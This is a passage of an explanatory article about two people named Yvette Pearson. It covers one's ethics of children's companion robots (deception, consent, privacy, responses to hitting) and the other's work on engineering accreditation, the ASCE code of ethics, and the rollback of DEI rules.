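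Pearson replies that adults deceive children all the time. Many parents keep up the story of Santa Claus, or tell a child that a scribble is impressive art. She thinks a child's belief that a robot has feelings, or is a true friend, may be a problem only in some cases, such as when the child spends too little time with parents and other children. In the play paper, she and Borenstein add, following Coeckelbergh, that children can be just as wrong about what other people feel. They also suggest that robots might give children more opportunities for make-believe rather than deceiving them.

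The comparison with Santa Claus is weaker when a company is selling the robot. Parents usually tell the story for the child's pleasure, and they know the child well enough to drop it if it causes distress. A manufacturer doesn't know the child, and it may earn more the longer the child goes on believing. The problem arises when a company's income depends on the child's mistake. Film studios also make money from make-believe, but they get the price of the ticket whether or not the child thinks the characters are real. Pearson could accept this, because she also objects to deceptive design and the exploitation of attachments, but her examples from family life make the commercial case look less serious than it is.

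*Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) uses the philosopher John Danaher's distinction between two kinds of robot deception. In "superficial state deception", a robot appears to have a capacity it lacks, such as the capacity for friendship. In "hidden state deception", it conceals a capacity it has, such as the ability to record. The paper treats hidden capacities as more likely to harm a child, but warns that a false appearance of friendship may also do harm over many meetings. Pearson's Santa Claus argument is at best a defence of the false appearance, and does not justify hiding a robot's ability to record.

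Pearson wants companies to explain clearly what their robots can and cannot do. That would help parents, but it might not help children much, judging by those who met the robot Kismet.

### Why a parent's consent may not protect a child

Most of the worries so far resemble worries about children's dealings with people or television, but Pearson regards consent as different. Children cannot give informed consent to the collection of their data, so their parents decide for them, and she doubts that this is enough to protect a child's long-term interests.

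Her examples are toys that families bought for use at home. Mattel's Hello Barbie, a talking doll, had a light that showed when it was recording. The recordings went to a company called ToyTalk, which analysed them to maintain and improve its speech recognition. Parents could know all this and still have little idea what else ToyTalk might do with the recordings. In February 2017, Germany banned another doll, Genesis's My Friend Cayla, as an illegal eavesdropping device. The same year, hackers accessed 2 million voice recordings of children and parents from CloudPets toys, which the maker had protected very poorly. Parents who let the company store their messages had not agreed to let strangers hear them.

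Pearson argues that people who bought such dolls probably thought they were getting an engaging toy. They were unlikely to consider that recordings could reveal the family's routines, including when the house would be empty or a child would be alone. A remark about drugs or an illness might, much later, lead to someone losing a job or facing legal penalties. Visitors and playmates are at risk too, although nobody has asked them or their parents for permission. She also thinks openness is not enough, because a company may be honest about selling data to a buyer who then misuses it.

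Sharkey and Sharkey raise a harder case, in which a child tells the robot about abuse by a parent. The parent who consented to the recording may then be the person the child needs protection from. Pearson sees a possible benefit in such conversations, since designers could make a robot alert a parent, guardian or social worker to signs of abuse. She cites a 2016 study by Cindy Bethel and colleagues in which children were more likely to tell a robot interviewer about bullying than a human one. However, alerting the wrong parent could put the child in more danger. Marketers could also use children's willingness to confide in robots. Pearson hopes that a legal duty to report abuse, which already exists in some places, might make companies think harder about what they collect.

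She extends the argument to robots that analyse faces. Some Chinese preschools use robots to check arriving children for infections such as conjunctivitis. A wrong result could get a healthy child sent home, and a correct one could expose a condition the parents were managing and had chosen not to disclose.

Robots in health care had caused fewer privacy problems by 2020. My Special Aflac Duck, a toy that comforts children with cancer, went only to licensed health care facilities, and its makers disguised its identifier so that it was very hard to trace to one child. Pearson suggests that stricter privacy rules may explain the difference, or that such robots may not interest hackers and advertisers.

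### What should a robot do when a child kicks it?

Children sometimes hit robots, and Pearson worries about the child, who may be learning to behave badly. Shelly, a robotic tortoise that researchers from Naver Labs and two South Korean universities presented in 2018, is meant to discourage hitting. It lights up and dances with its limbs when a child pets it gently. If a child hits it too hard, it retreats into its shell and stays dormant for a short time.

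In the play paper, Pearson and Borenstein had considered how a robot should respond to a child who keeps kicking it. It could ignore the kicks, tell the child off or refuse to play. They thought a robot meant to help children learn to behave should show that bad behaviour has consequences, as a dog does by growling or a cat by scratching, but should never hurt the child. They would let a robot refuse to play for a set time, but wanted a human carer nearby to deal with anything more complicated. Shelly works almost exactly as they described.

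In their 2021 chapter, they make the larger claim that robots could in principle nurture children's virtues by encouraging prosocial behaviour and discouraging antisocial behaviour. But virtue is more than good behaviour, and a child may stop hitting Shelly only because a dormant tortoise is boring. Pearson and Borenstein noticed a similar difficulty in the study of robotic and stuffed dogs, where the children may have treated the robot better out of respect or just out of fear.

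They also mention an encouraging case in which an autistic boy wanted a robot called Bandit to play tag. When he realised that it wasn't going to, he said, "Now I know how my teachers feel." He had apparently learned something about people from the robot's failure to play. But he was one child, and other children react differently. Turkle describes a six-year-old who told Kismet to "shut up" and stuffed objects into its mouth.

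Shelly also complicates the debate about deception. Its withdrawal probably works best on a child who thinks the tortoise is hurt or frightened, the kind of false belief that worries Sharkey and Sharkey. Pearson can defend it more easily than a robot that sells things, because the illusion serves the child. She would still have to ask who chooses the lesson. In the 2020 essay, she says that parents see nudging children towards certain behaviour as part of their duty, but that nudges from anyone else need careful regulation.

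### Rules for robots, and Pearson's later work

Pearson ended the American Scientist essay by calling for federal regulations and industry standards in the United States. The safeguards she described there were mostly about privacy, and included COPPA, the US law on children's online privacy, and the kidSAFE certification scheme. Mattel told customers that Hello Barbie complied with both.

By October 2025 lawmakers had begun to address companionship itself, but mainly in software. Yang and colleagues report that new measures in California and New York were primarily about chatbots and did not account for the stronger attachment a physical body can create. The European Union's AI Act subjected companion AI to transparency requirements rather than classing it as high-risk, though Italy had fined the developer of the chatbot Replika. Japan relied largely on voluntary compliance. Campaigners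 wanted more done. Some had filed complaints with the US Federal Trade Commission, and Common Sense Media, which rates media for families, judged AI companions "unacceptable" for minors.

Transparency rules would give parents some of the information Pearson asked for in 2020. That may not be enough under her own argument about consent, since parents can read a notice without understanding what they are agreeing to. Disclosure would also have done little for Moxie's owners, who needed a robot that still worked. According to Yang and colleagues, no jurisdiction had passed a right-to-repair law for companion robots.

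Pearson does not seem to have commented publicly on Moxie, AI toys or companion chatbots. The publication list on her Old Dominion University profile can't be used to check this, because it stops in 2017 and omits the 2020 essay and the 2021 chapter. Her latest known public work on robots is CITI Program's November 2023 webinar *Healthcare Robot Ethics*, on their use in hospitals, care homes and other places of treatment. One of its aims is to teach researchers and clinicians which ethical concerns are specific to children.

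## What has the engineer Yvette E. Pearson done on accreditation and diversity?

The engineer Yvette E. Pearson, who had no part in the philosopher's work on robots, has spent much of her career on the criteria that engineering degrees must meet and the code of ethics that civil engineers must follow. She has worked to get diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) into both.

She comes from Baton Rouge, Louisiana, and has cerebral palsy. According to Harner, in *Dr. Yvette E. Pearson*, she never pictured herself as an engineer when she was a girl, but her mother encouraged her to study engineering at college. She trained in civil engineering and chemistry, and has taught engineering since the mid-1990s. From 2007 to 2016 she taught at the University of Texas at Arlington, where she was associate chair of civil engineering for part of that time and won a teaching award from the university system's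 regents in 2013. UT System's *Regents' Outstanding Teaching Awards* lists her as Yvette Pearson Weatherton, so a search under her present name may miss some of her earlier work.

She also spent three years at the National Science Foundation, in the division that funds undergraduate education. According to ASCE, she managed about $80 million in grants there. Since she went from the foundation to Rice in 2016, those years must overlap with her time at Arlington. She was probably on loan from the university, as is common at the foundation.

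She began at Rice as associate dean for accreditation and assessment. According to SWE Magazine, a conversation with student leaders of the Society of Women Engineers led the engineering school to pay more attention to DEI and to put her in charge of that work. She set up and chaired the school's diversity committee. When she moved to the University of Texas at Dallas, its student newspaper, The Mercury, reported that she had also worked with researchers from two other institutions on using data to tackle bias in faculty hiring committees. She became vice president for DEI at UT Dallas in August 2021, and by February 2026 she was an associate dean in two of its schools.

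### How an engineering degree gets its accreditation

ABET, the main US body that accredits engineering degree programmes, is a non-profit with 34 member societies, including ASCE. It assesses individual degree programmes rather than whole universities, and by 2021 it had accredited more than 4,000 in 41 countries.

A programme first writes a self-study to show that it meets eight general criteria. These cover its students, its aims, what graduates must be able to do, continuous improvement, the curriculum, the faculty, the facilities and the university's support. Many branches of engineering have extra criteria. Evaluators then visit, and a commission makes the final decision. ABET's *Accreditation Policy and Procedure Manual (APPM), 2025-2026* puts the burden of proof on the programme.

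The evaluators have a good deal of discretion. ASCE's *Commentary on the ABET Program Criteria for Civil and Similarly Named Programs* (2024) calls evaluation "an inherently subjective process" and tries to make evaluators' judgments more consistent. For the extra civil engineering criteria, a department only has to show that it teaches each topic at the right level, usually with syllabuses, assignments and samples of student work. It doesn't have to offer a separate course on each topic or prove that students have mastered it.

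The engineer has worked on both sides of this process. An associate dean for accreditation makes sure that a school's departments can produce the evidence, an evaluator checks it, and a commissioner helps decide whether the programme passes and what future criteria should be. According to ASCE, she had been an evaluator for seven years when she joined ABET's engineering commission in July 2020. By September 2026 she sat on the commission's executive committee and chaired its criteria committee, according to ABET's *Accreditation Commissions*. ABET lists her there under the PEER Group, a consulting firm she founded, rather than UT Dallas.

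### How diversity entered ABET's criteria and left again

In 2015, ABET set up a committee to consider how its criteria could better support underrepresented groups. New engineering criteria took effect with the accreditation visits of autumn 2019, and the engineer welcomed them in *Inclusion, Diversity Now Factor Into Accreditation Standards* (2019), an article for the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). The criteria cut the list of things graduates must be able to do from 11 to seven, but she was more interested in the wording. Students now had to help create an inclusive environment in their teams and communicate with "a range of audiences", which she took to include people without technical training. Previously, the only diversity ABET required in a team was a mix of disciplines.

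She concluded that engineers should design with the people who will use what they build, not just for them. She also recommended universal design, which means making things usable by as wide a range of people as possible. ABET gave her its Claire L. Felbinger Award for Diversity and Inclusion the same year, with a $10,000 prize.

The engineering commission also began work in 2019 on a stronger requirement, which would have applied to what departments taught. *Civil Engineering Program Implementation of Proposed ABET EAC Criterion 5* (Morse, Saviz and Delatte, 2025) traces its history. The body that approves the commission's changes backed the proposal in October 2022, and a voluntary trial began in the 2023–24 round of reviews. Forty institutions with 185 programmes took part, and the results did not affect their accreditation.

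By June 2023, several American states had passed or proposed laws to stop accreditors from including DEI in their reviews. ABET said that the laws already passed did not directly affect its criteria, but it did not want to put any university at legal risk and was reconsidering its timetable. In October 2024, its governing bodies nevertheless approved a requirement for "content that ensures awareness of diversity, equity, and inclusion for professional practice" (ABET 2024). The content had to be consistent with the university's mission, and the rule was to apply from 2025–26.

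It never took effect. President Trump issued an executive order against federal DEI programmes on 20 January 2025, and ABET's board voted two weeks later to remove DEI and accessibility from all its criteria. The board also told its commissions to stop applying such criteria in reviews already under way. *STEM Accreditor Drops DEIA From Its Standards* (Moody, 2025) quotes an email in which ABET cited "heightened scrutiny of higher education and accreditation" but did not argue that the content had been a mistake.

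The board went further than cancelling the new requirement. ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs, 2025* also lack much of the language that the engineer had praised in 2019:

| | Earlier wording | Wording for 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| What a student team creates | "a collaborative and inclusive environment" | "a collaborative environment" |
| Who belongs in a team | People "of diverse backgrounds, skills, or perspectives" | "more than one person" |
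| Complex problems | May involve "diverse groups of stakeholders" | No mention of stakeholders |
| Examples of design constraints | Include accessibility, usability and ergonomics | Include usability and ergonomics, but not accessibility |
| Communication | With "a range of audiences" | Unchanged |
| Principles that civil engineering students apply | Sustainability, risk, resilience, diversity, equity and inclusion | Sustainability, risk and resilience |

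The engineer's own part is clearest in the last row. Before the 2025 vote, civil engineering was the only branch whose extra criteria mentioned diversity, equity and inclusion by name. Those criteria took effect in 2024–25, so they lasted less than a year. In 2023 ABET said that she had spent the previous two years on the ASCE committee that revised them and had helped develop the proposal. She was also a commissioner while the engineering commission worked on the wider requirement, but that alone doesn't show how much she contributed to it. ABET's board, not her commission, decided to remove the wording.

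In autumn 2024, just before the reversal, Morse and colleagues surveyed about 260 heads of civil engineering and got 44 replies. About 80 per cent rated DEI as of medium or high importance to their programme, and about 90 per cent to the profession. Only 23 per cent thought it would be easy to add to the curriculum, and many asked for examples. Support among all heads was probably lower, since those who cared about the subject had more reason to answer and the three researchers filled in the survey themselves. Two of the researchers, Morse and Saviz, now sit on the commission's executive committee with the engineer.

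ABET's criteria still include some of its work on inclusion. They require universities to foster a "respectful environment", a rule ABET approved along with the DEI requirement in 2024. Civil engineering students must also still learn to apply a code of ethics to ethical dilemmas. If their department uses ASCE's code, they will find many of the same ideas in it.

### What ASCE's code asks of a civil engineer

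Before 2017, ASCE's code did not mention discrimination directly. Its conduct committee had still acted against members for discriminatory behaviour, under a general duty to uphold the honour and dignity of the profession (ASCE, 2021). In July 2017 ASCE added Canon 8, its first new canon in more than 65 years. It required engineers to treat everyone fairly and encourage equitable participation, regardless of race, sex, disability, religion, politics or family circumstances.

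Three guidelines explained what this meant. Two were about treating people with dignity and not discriminating against or harassing them. The third told engineers to consider the diversity of the community and to "endeavor in good faith to include diverse perspectives" when planning and doing their work. *The American Society of Civil Engineers' Canon 8* (Phillips et al., 2018), a paper of which the engineer Pearson is second author, says that this requirement set the canon apart from other engineering societies' codes. For example, an engineer planning a road through a town would have to try to include the views of residents without cars.

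The engineer was vice chair of ASCE's diversity committee, which began developing the canon with ASCE's ethics committee in 2015. SWE Magazine credits her especially for her leadership on the third guideline. That fits her 2019 article, which highlights the same guideline and connects it with designing alongside communities.

In 2020 ASCE replaced the canons with a code that groups an engineer's duties by whom or what they concern, in this order: society, the natural and built environment, the profession, clients and employers, and peers. Duties to a higher group normally take precedence, and protecting public health, safety and welfare comes before everything else. The *Code of Ethics* puts two of Canon 8's concerns under society. Engineers must treat everyone with respect and reject discrimination and harassment, and they must consider the community's "diverse historical, social, and cultural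 needs" in their work. Since society ranks above clients, an engineer should not ignore those needs just because a client asks.

The new wording ranks the duty to the community higher than before, but an engineer could meet that duty by studying the community's needs without asking anyone who lives there. The 2017 guideline called for people's perspectives, which is closer to Yvette E. Pearson's idea of designing with communities.

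By then she was the first chair of Members of Society Advancing an Inclusive Culture (MOSAIC), a council that ASCE formed in 2019 to advise its board on DEI. Harner credits MOSAIC with "significant input" into the 2020 code, and SWE Magazine says the council worked to spread the 2017 principles throughout the document. These accounts come from her new employer and the society giving her an award, which both had reason to praise her, but they describe a team's work and neither presents her as the code's author.

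ASCE can enforce the code against its own members. According to ASCE Texas Section's *21st Century Ethics*, members must obey the code and report violations, which a committee investigates. But by its own terms, the code doesn't set a standard of care, the legal measure of whether a professional has been negligent. An engineer who ignores a community's needs may therefore face a complaint at ASCE without having broken the law.

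ASCE has not retreated on diversity as ABET has. While the engineer led MOSAIC, it rewrote the society's diversity policy, which dates from 1993, and titled it "Justice, Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion". The latest version, which ASCE's board adopted in July 2026, still commits the society to removing "systemic barriers" (ASCE, 2026).

### Why change institutions?

The engineer's interest in rules follows from her view of what keeps people out of engineering. She struggled with mathematics at school, and thinks few people would have expected a Black, disabled girl to become an engineer. She became one because of her mother, Geraldine, and told ABET that her work is meant to help "other Yvettes" who "don't have 'Geraldines' at home". If a student's career depends on having the right parent, a university that relies on individual determination will lose many people who could have succeeded.

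When she arrived at UT Dallas, she criticised universities for concentrating on numbers. She accepted that numbers matter, but said recruiting people to "check boxes" does nothing about the barriers they meet afterwards. She described justice, equity, inclusion and diversity to The Mercury as a stack of blocks, with justice at the bottom and diversity on top, so a university that adds only diversity will not keep it for long. She offered this as a way of thinking about the problem and gave no figures, but researchers could test it by comparing how long people stay at universities that only recruit and at universities that also change how they work.

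She still gives individuals a large role. She told the newspaper that a university's climate is "everybody's job", and, judging by its subtitle, her book *Making a Difference* is about how personal conduct can lead to change. In 2020 she started a podcast, *Engineering Change*, about overcoming barriers to DEI in engineering education.

The published figures on her work cover funding and the podcast's audience. ASCE credits teams she led with raising and managing about $6.4 million, and her clients and workshop participants with more than $10 million. By 2023 ABET put the funding from her university and consulting work at over $40 million and said the podcast had listeners in more than 80 countries. None of these figures shows whether more disabled, Black or female students completed engineering degrees, the result that would best support her case.

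### Texas bans DEI offices

In Texas, by contrast, Senate Bill 17 has since January 2024 barred public universities from keeping offices or programmes dedicated to supporting historically underrepresented groups, such as people of colour or LGBTQ people. Axios' *University of Texas at Dallas lays off DEI staff* adds that the law does not affect student organisations or limit support for low-income students or those who are the first in their family to attend college.

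UT Dallas closed its DEI office at the end of 2023 and created an Office of Campus Resources and Support to house four resource centres, improve access for students and employees, and run training that complied with the law. In April 2024 the university's president, Richard Benson, announced that the new office would close at the end of the month, eliminating about 20 jobs, according to KERA's *UT Dallas to eliminate 20 jobs because of DEI ban* (2024). In August 2023 he had assured a meeting of university leaders that no DEI employee at UT Dallas would lose a job because of the law.

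Brandon Creighton, the Republican state senator who wrote the law, had written to the state's universities in March, warning them not to simply rename their offices or change job titles. He presented the ban as a way to create "a merit-based environment" in which every student and employee could excel. Critics also argue that DEI programmes discriminate because they help only certain groups. The engineer had rejected part of this case in 2021, when she said that recruiting a more diverse range of people does not mean "lowering a bar". Her point is about standards and doesn't settle whether a public university should run services for particular groups.

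Opponents of the law focused on how universities were applying it. The University of Texas at Austin dismissed about 60 people in the same month. The Texas Tribune reported that the state conference of the American Association of University Professors and the Texas branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, objected that many of those dismissed had already moved to jobs unrelated to DEI. The two groups also saw possible attacks on free speech. Some students had earlier called the university's response an overcorrection, after it closed a multicultural centre and ended a scholarship programme for undocumented students.

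The UT Dallas office that closed in April was more than the old one renamed. Its work included disability services, which the university continued in other departments. That suggests Benson and his colleagues thought at least this part of the work was lawful.

The engineer stayed at UT Dallas. *The Lens* (2024), the magazine of its science school, introduced her as a new associate dean for academic affairs and strategic initiatives and an associate professor. By November 2025 she was also the engineering school's associate dean for effectiveness and accountability, according to UT Dallas' *Leadership*. In February 2026 ASCE announced her Outstanding Projects and Leaders (OPAL) award for education, which was also for programmes on sustainability and universal design.
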